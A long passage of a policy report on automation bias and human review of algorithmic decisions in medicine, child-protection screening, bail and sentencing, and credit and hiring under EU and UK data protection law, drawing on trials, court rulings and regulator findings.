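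*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a larger trial. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, again with serious errors in three. Half also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the result suggests that doctors benefit from knowing which recommendations to distrust. The FDA's list of disclosures includes missing data and a model's known limits, but not an estimate of how likely a particular recommendation is to be wrong.

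Doctors do not always make full use of correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that compared 50 physicians with and without access to GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Results have since improved. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. But the trial did not show that doctors and AI together outperformed AI alone.

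### The case for the lighter rule and the case against it

The best argument for the lighter rule is the average gains from decision support. If the software usually improves diagnoses, delaying it also harms patients, and exempt software reaches clinicians without FDA review. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes wider use and faster market access as aims of the January changes. Small developers, and hospitals that want a tool for an uncommon disease, probably gain most from avoiding the cost of a review.

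Another argument rests on professional responsibility. Doctors are licensed and answer for their decisions, and they already rely on textbooks, journals and colleagues that the FDA does not approve. Under the U.S. Code, they may use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Software that finds the relevant page of a guideline is much closer to a textbook than to a pacemaker, and it would be strange to regulate it more strictly than the guideline itself.

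That argument is convincing for the kidney program but much weaker for a statistical or language model. The FDA recommends that developers disclose validation results, which indicate how often the model is wrong, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not ask developers to measure how well clinicians catch errors. A model can therefore qualify for the exemption even if its errors are so persuasive that clinicians seldom notice them.

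Professional responsibility can also put the burden on the wrong people. A doctor with a full waiting room is in a poor position to judge whether a validation dataset was adequate. Health care providers have similarly told the FDA that the companies that make generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

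A modest reform would keep the exemption for software whose advice a clinician can reproduce from a cited guideline, and require evidence from user testing for the rest. Developers could plant errors in test cases, as the trials did, and report how often clinicians catch them. Chanda and colleagues recommend something similar, with results reported separately for cases where the software is wrong. This would cost far less than a large clinical trial, although clinicians who expect planted errors may be more alert during the test than at work.

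The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no policy changes, but the agency plans to issue draft guidance over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the discussion paper would rate risk partly by how independently the software acts, on a scale from information that leaves the decision open to fully autonomous action. Software that only informs a doctor would rate low on that scale, even if the doctor usually follows its recommendations.

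## Risk scores for child-protection screeners and judges

Public officials also review model outputs when they decide whether to investigate a family or release a defendant before trial. They often override these outputs, so the quality of the overrides is a bigger concern here than rubber-stamping. In child protection, the overrides seem useful, mainly because workers hear the current allegation, which the models leave out. In one large US city, however, nine in ten judges did worse than the model when they overrode it.

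### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator, unless the law requires an investigation, as it does for reports of sexual abuse, for example. Since August 2016, screeners have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports about the family, to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

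The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and screeners saw the highest score across both predictions and all the children. In an example from the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and a younger child scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse.

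Only screeners and their supervisors see the score, so it cannot influence how investigators and caseworkers judge what they find in the home.

At first, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" label on the report, and a screener who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. By 2024 the county had replaced the number with a default recommendation in the clearest cases. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household. It is not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. Supervisors regularly override these defaults. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff agreed with 61% of the automatic flags for investigation, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

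### When the tool showed wrong scores

For a time after the launch, the software sometimes read real entries in the county's database as zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for reports up to December 2017, compared them with the scores shown on the screen, and found that most of the errors were small.

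The screeners had been paying attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for reports that deserved the mandatory label. They also resisted many of the tool's errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate a report that deserved the label as one that carried it.

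Screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those where the label was a mistake, a fairly small difference. They may simply have been cautious, since an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger.

Besides the score, screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, where the entries that the software had read as zeros were still correct. Many had done the job without a score, so they had practice reading those records. Screeners who start after a tool's introduction will not have that practice. The glitch was also an easy kind of error to correct, and the study can't show whether screeners would notice a mistake in the records themselves.

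The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing screeners the inputs might have exposed the zeros, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners said they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some ran it again with slightly different data to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow it.

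### A randomised trial in Colorado

Catching a wrong score is useful only if the correct score helps children, and Allegheny County's own figures don't establish whether it does. After the county introduced a later version of its tool, the children it investigated had higher scores on average, but the share it accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) attributes at least part of the fall to possible effects of policy changes. Service and removal figures are also imperfect measures of harm because they depend partly on the agency's own decisions.

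*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital records instead. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly chose, for each household, whether the team could see a score like Allegheny's. The team looked at the score after someone had read the allegation aloud. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

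| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

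All six measures fell, though none of the changes is significant at the usual 5% level. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant at that level (*p* = 0.046). This is reasonably good evidence that the score protected children, but the true reduction in injuries could be quite different from the estimated 21%.

The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they had it. With the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Someone who measured only how often workers agreed with the score would have concluded that it made no difference.

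Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and timing somewhat more often in their notes, and almost all the benefit came in complicated cases. The designers had also left the current allegation out of the model, so the workers always had something to add. But seeing any score at all may simply have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

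Nobody could test whether the model would have done better alone, partly because state law requires some allegations to be investigated whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the model, this policy did slightly worse than workers who had the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their conclusion that workers with the score do better than the model alone is therefore plausible for child harm, but the trial does not establish it.

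Elsewhere, workers may use a score less. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Both criticisms are true of these models, but a worker can make them about any score, including a correct one, so they do not show that a particular override was justified.

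### Racial disparities with and without discretion

A model that learns from past removals may repeat past discrimination, and workers may discriminate when they override it. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* reports that researchers found racial disparities in which children the Allegheny tool flagged for mandatory investigation. The county cites an analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the tool narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children with the highest scores from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Both findings can be true, because a tool with a racial disparity can still reduce a larger one among screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the tool's first 17 months.

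Researchers can use the Colorado trial to compare workers alone, workers with the score, and a simulation of the score alone. Workers without the score investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was smaller among workers who had the score, though the sample included only 170 Black children and the estimate is imprecise. Decisions based on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated by themselves, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to those children. Workers with the score came closest to equal investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income.

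The evidence on health is weaker than the county's summary implies. The summary says the Colorado tool reduced the racial gap in injury hospitalisations by 56%, a figure from a 2022 version of the study. Grimon and Mills have since found that a software problem made their earlier results on health disparities look highly significant. The current estimates still point to smaller gaps but are not statistically significant.

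Discretion does not always have this effect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on sentencing in Virginia in which judges' departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

### From a risk score to a bail recommendation

US judges use similar scores soon after an arrest, when they decide whether to release a defendant until trial and on what conditions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to produce separate scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

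Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a simpler rule used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool adds up points for the risk of a new crime, converts the total to a score from 1 to 6, and recommends detention at 6. As in the cost-loss rule, the right cut-off depends on how bad a new offence is compared with jailing someone who would not have committed one.

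A recommendation can affect judges separately from the risk score. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) describes a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges already saw risk scores and, from June 2011, also received recommendations for cases below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Judges may have felt that a recommendation would shield them from blame if a defendant they released went on to offend.

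### The missing-outcome problem

A hurricane forecaster's mistakes become visible within days, but a judge's mistakes become visible only when somebody the judge released commits a crime. If the judge detains somebody who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. If the judge had released all 100, the number could have been anything from 16 to 36, depending on what the 20 detained defendants would have done. Researchers could assume that these 20 would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but the judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If researchers make no assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the data from the mid-Atlantic city are compatible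 with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. Let *r* be the share of all defendants whom judges release and who then offend, and *s* the share whom they release and who behave well. Let *g* be the unknown share who would behave well if released. Wrong releases make up *r*, and wrong detentions make up *g* − *s*, so

error rate = *r* + *g* − *s*.

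Nobody can observe *g*, but if chance determines which cases come with a score, *g* should be the same in both groups and cancel out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose *r* is 15% and *s* is 60% without the score, and 14% and 62% with it. Then the score reduced the error rate by 3 percentage points, even though both error rates are unknown.

### The Dane County trial

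*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to a trial in Dane County, treating cash bail as equivalent to detention. The judge received the tool's output in a random half of the 1,891 hearings studied.

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the output | Judge saw the output |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
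| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's agreement with the tool's recommendations rose from about 70% to 75%, so the recommendations had some influence. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the tool changed which defendants had to post it more than how many. The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crimes, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have offended.

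These were interim data, and Grimon and Mills point out that Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge. A tool can do little to improve the decisions of a judge who already decides well, so the result is weak evidence of what the same tool would do elsewhere.

### Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who do not

Angelova and colleagues could compare 62 judges because the court assigned cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

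Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, so nearly all the outcomes for those defendants are known. The researchers used the trend across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes if a judge released everyone below that score. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a lenient judge will have more defendants who offend, even if the judge is excellent at telling who is dangerous.

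On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the tool, but the two comparisons treated leniency differently. The Dane County tool would have imposed cash bail on about 36% of defendants, far more than the judge did. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers made the algorithm exactly as lenient as each judge. Some of the Dane County tool's poor performance therefore probably comes from a strict cut-off, which officials could change, and not from a poor ranking of defendants.

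A court could not easily restrict overrides to the best judges, because it would have trouble identifying them. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, and the better judges were much like the others in age, politics and experience. The only notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not find them by counting overrides.

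### Why private information helps some reviewers

The successful and unsuccessful judges also overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar in the data. They apparently differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge sees but the algorithm does not use. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so much of their private information was in that report, including the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer.

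Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' private information improved their release decisions. They built a second model that predicted the decisions of the successful and unsuccessful judges from only the facts the algorithm used, in effect simulating each group without its private information. The successful judges did better than their simulated versions, so the private information had helped them, while the unsuccessful judges did worse than theirs, so it had mostly added noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result in earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues, where a model trained to imitate judges reduced crime more than the judges did.

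A fact improves a prediction only if the reviewer gives it roughly the right weight. Suppose the recorded facts put a defendant's risk at 20%, and a judge detains anyone above 30%. The judge then notices an out-of-state address, which actually raises the risk to 22%. If the judge treats it as raising the risk to 35%, he or she will detain someone the algorithm would correctly have released. If the report also mentions a threat to a witness that raises the true risk to 40%, and the judge overlooks it, he or she may release someone who should have been detained under the same threshold.

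The unsuccessful judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses and too little on the aggravating factors in the report. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, although that arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk. In a survey, they attached more importance than the successful judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

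The missing-outcome problem probably makes these habits hard to break. A judge who detains everyone with an out-of-state address never sees how those defendants would have behaved if released, and so gets no evidence that the habit is mistaken. Child-protection screeners have a similar difficulty with families they do not investigate, but their private information is better than the judge's, because an allegation about what happened to a child this week is directly relevant to whether somebody should visit.

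### Fading effects and outside pressure

Judges' use of scores also changes over time. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that a Kentucky law requiring the use of risk assessments changed how judges set bail, but the effect faded as they returned to their old habits. The research on Virginia sentencing that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review also found that the tool's influence declined. The opposite happened among the radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's findings in the second year than at first. An early evaluation can therefore overstate or understate a tool's effect, depending on the setting.

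Public pressure can push judges back towards following recommendations, at least briefly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. This fits Albright's suggestion that judges use recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame.

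### State v. Loomis

Courts have mostly worried that judges will rely on scores too much. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a judge may consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing an offender. But the judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison the offender or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

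The court also required written warnings to the judge in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. One warning is that the company keeps secret how it weights the factors. Another is that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

It makes sense to require more than a score at sentencing, because a sentence also has to reflect the seriousness of the crime, which even an accurate prediction of future offending can't settle. A bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. An offender can also challenge a judge's stated reasons on appeal more easily than a secret formula.

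The rule is weaker as a protection against error. It requires the judge to have independent reasons, but it does not require anyone to check whether those reasons predict anything. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, made worse decisions by relying on an out-of-state address, which counts as an independent reason.

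## Credit and hiring scores under European and UK data protection law

Under Loomis, a judge needs reasons besides the score, but the rules for lenders and employers under European data protection law depend mainly on whether a person took a real part in the decision. An EU company may not refuse somebody a loan or a job by software alone, with three exceptions. The UK had the same rule until February 2026, when it began to allow most automated decisions as long as the people affected can ask for a person to review them. Neither set of rules applies if a person is genuinely involved from the start, so companies have an incentive to say that someone is. UK employers have said this even when nobody had properly read the candidates' applications.

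### What Article 22 covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 restricts certain automated decisions and applies only if three conditions are all met.

There must be a decision about a person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the term covers more than a final yes or no. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples of what does and does not count in its draft guidance on the UK's version of the law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A payment system that rejects a type of card the business does not accept is only applying a rule that a person has already set, so it is not making a decision. A lettings platform does make one when it weighs somebody's payment history and ratings from past landlords, because the outcome depends on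 an evaluation of that person.

The GDPR's restriction applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their work performance or reliability. The GDPR does not specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated, and many disputes are about this.

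Finally, the decision must have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Refusing a visa or a state benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions with a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation normally has neither effect.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, EU or national law authorises it, or it is necessary for a contract with the person. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It must also disclose that it makes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

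In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 is a prohibition, although its wording as a right suggests that people have to claim it. A company can therefore break it even if nobody complains. This matters to applicants who receive a standard rejection and don't know that software produced it.

### When the score is the decision

That judgment is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets.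 It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA's position has some intuitive force. A credit score refuses nobody a loan, just as the Skagit River forecast did not order anyone to leave home. The Court of Justice of the EU nevertheless found that the score met all three conditions:

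- **Decision.** The judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will meet their payments.
- **Solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.
- **Significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that "draws strongly" on the score in this way makes the score itself significant for the applicant.

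The judges applied the word "solely" to the production of the score, not to the bank's handling of the application, so a loan officer who signs the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. The officer's actions matter only to the third condition, as evidence of how heavily the bank relies on the score. If officers often lend to people with low scores because of other facts in the file, the score does not determine the outcome, and producing it is probably not a decision.

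The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, it would have had to explain the logic to OQ, but it generally could not, because SCHUFA had sent it a result without the reasoning. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duty to, because it would not have made a decision. Two companies could then avoid the duty to explain by dividing the work between them.

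The ruling still allows credit scores, but an agency needs one of the three exceptions if lenders rely on its scores this heavily. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German law on scoring could provide an exception for SCHUFA, and it doubted that the law qualified, because it regulates the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

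The judges gave no figure for "strongly", and a bank's refusal rate is an imperfect guide to how much its officers rely on a score. Suppose 200 applicants fall below a bank's preferred score and its officers refuse 196 of them, or 98%. Even without the score, the officers might have refused most of the same people because of their income and debts. The bank could find out by hiding the score from officers for a random sample of such applicants. If the officers still refused 95%, the score would be adding little. If they refused only 45%, it would be changing the outcome for about half of these applicants. Article 22 doesn't require such a test, but the results would be much better evidence than the refusal rate.

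### The KSV1870 decision in Austria

In September 2025 the Austrian Data Protection Authority applied this reasoning to KSV1870, a credit agency, after complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier called Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection.

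KSV1870's score had been a decisive criterion, so the authority held that the agency had itself made an automated decision. None of the exceptions applied, because the agency had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the score, and the consumer had not explicitly consented. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from using the consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without consent.

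The energy supplier had also made an automated decision, but the authority accepted that this one was necessary for entering into a contract. It reprimanded the supplier only for telling the consumer too little. The same rejection was therefore lawful for the supplier but unlawful for the agency, because the contract exception is worded to cover a company that deals with the applicant, not an agency in the background. This is awkward in practice, since the supplier may automate its decision but the agency may not provide the score it depends on. The order protects only the person who complained. Other consumers will benefit if KSV1870 changes its general practice, or if they complain as well.

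On September 30, 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers about credit card applications that its software had rejected. The authority did not fine the company for automating the decisions.

### How a court tests a claim of human review

The Austrian authority found no human involvement at all. Cases are harder when a company says its staff made the decision. Uber deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud after its software flagged suspicious activity. When drivers challenged this, Uber said that specialist employees had investigated and decided. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this explanation in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the employees' involvement had been little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees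 had, and it had not talked to the drivers in person before deciding.

This approach puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because only the company knows who looked at a file and for how long. It also treats the quality of the review as a separate question from whether the result was correct. The drivers did not have to prove that the fraud findings were wrong to show that the decisions were automated. A company that reviews cases carefully can satisfy the test and still deactivate an honest driver.

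### Proposals to change Article 22

Article 22 itself is unchanged so far, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new version would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban and making automated decisions easier.

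National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the new structure. In an April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council presidency explained that its compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. But the June draft of the governments' position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), retains a less conspicuous part of the original proposal, under which a company relying on the contract exception could automate a decision even if a person were able to make it.

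The proposed clarification would be valuable to a bank with loan officers. On a strict reading of "necessary", the officers' ability to assess applications suggests that automation is merely convenient. With the clarification, the bank could refuse applicants by software alone and afterwards provide human review only to those who asked for it. The change would do little for an agency like KSV1870, which has no contract with the applicant to rely on.

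The governments announced an agreed position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and the two sides can then negotiate. Parliament is unlikely to push for a much weaker Article 22, judging by a joint draft report from two of its committees. That report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The EU's separate AI Act classes credit and hiring systems as high-risk, but its duties for these systems now start only in December 2027, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

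### From prohibition to safeguards in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "solely automated" | Not defined in the text | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision |
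| Starting point | Prohibited unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it | Allowed, with two restrictions |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Only with explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest, at least for contract and consent cases | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a right to contest |

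The second UK restriction is that an organisation cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for using data, to make a solely automated decision with significant effects. It can rely on ordinary legitimate interests if it weighs its own purposes against the effect on people. A UK lender can therefore use software alone to refuse a loan without showing that this is necessary for a contract, as long as it provides the safeguards and uses no sensitive data.

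The definition in Article 22A changes the law less than the new starting point does. The ICO had long advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and Parliament has now enacted a similar test. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could still change. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. But the ICO defines a decision as an outcome that may influence what somebody does next, which seems broad enough to cover a credit score.

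Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should examine the decision while the outcome can still change, and have the authority and discretion to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data behind the output. California's privacy rules contain a similar test. The ICO expects reviewers to do all this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A clerk who only enters the data does not count as a reviewer. Neither do the people who designed the system, because they did their work long before the person applied.

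A decision can rely heavily on automated information and still have meaningful human involvement. In one example, an attendance system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the records before issuing a warning. The ICO regards the manager's review as meaningful involvement. A complex profile is harder to review than a list of late arrivals, so organisations must take into account how much a decision relies on profiling.

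### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO examined how employers apply this test in automated recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings, reports on tools that score candidates for "fit" from their written answers and skills tests. The recruiter chooses which qualities count, such as adaptability, and how much weight to give each.

Most of the employers thought they were using the tools for decision support, because hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates for the next stage themselves. The ICO concluded that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they prevented overreliance when there were many applications.

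In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

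The same process therefore has human review for some candidates and is automated for others. If 1,000 people apply and the tool rates 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red, an employer could truthfully report that a trained manager with full authority handled all 1,000 applications. But the manager only confirmed the score for the 700 rated red, despite having the training and access to candidates' answers needed for a real review.

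This pattern also hides the mistakes that matter most to candidates. A manager who interviews a weak candidate with a green score will probably notice the error, but a strong candidate with a red score never gets an interview, so neither the manager nor the tool's developer learns of the mistake. Bail judges have the same difficulty with defendants they detain.

The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person genuinely considers every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Some employers have evidently automated openly. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals said that they automated rejections entirely.

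### Objections and replies

One complaint about the SCHUFA ruling is that it is unclear when reliance on a score becomes strong. Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, argue in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the ruling will be difficult to apply. They also question its premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to base a decision on the score alone.

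The uncertainty is real, but the point about contracts is weak, because a contract records what a lender promised and the Wiesbaden court had made a finding about what banks do. The ICO found a similar gap in recruitment, where employers used scores to make decisions even though many suppliers had not designed or marketed them for that purpose. A numerical threshold would be clearer but easy to evade. If the limit were a 95% refusal rate, a bank could stay below it by lending to a few low scorers each month.

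The complaint that SCHUFA puts the burden on the wrong company is harder to answer. The same score can be an automated decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does, and the agency may not know which bank is which. It could ask lenders how often they depart from the score, and the Court made it responsible mainly because only it can explain the calculation. But even a conscientious agency may have no lawful way to comply. It usually has no contract with the applicant, and Boardman and Lölfing point out that consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who withholds it will probably suffer for it and so does not give it freely. Legislation is the only remaining basis, so lawmakers who want lenders to be able to rely heavily on outside scores probably have to authorise the scoring themselves and set the safeguards.

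The rules may also encourage companies to employ token reviewers. In the EU, a human reviewer can turn a prohibited decision into a permitted one, so a company gains a lot by appearing to have one. The UK's approach reduces that gain by making open automation lawful. Some invented figures for the 700 red candidates show how much of the temptation remains:

| Employer's approach | Assumption | Staff time |
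|---|---|---|
| Real review of every candidate | 5 minutes each | 58 hours |
| Open automation with safeguards | 3% ask for human intervention, 30 minutes each | 10.5 hours |
| Token review | 5 seconds each | 1 hour |

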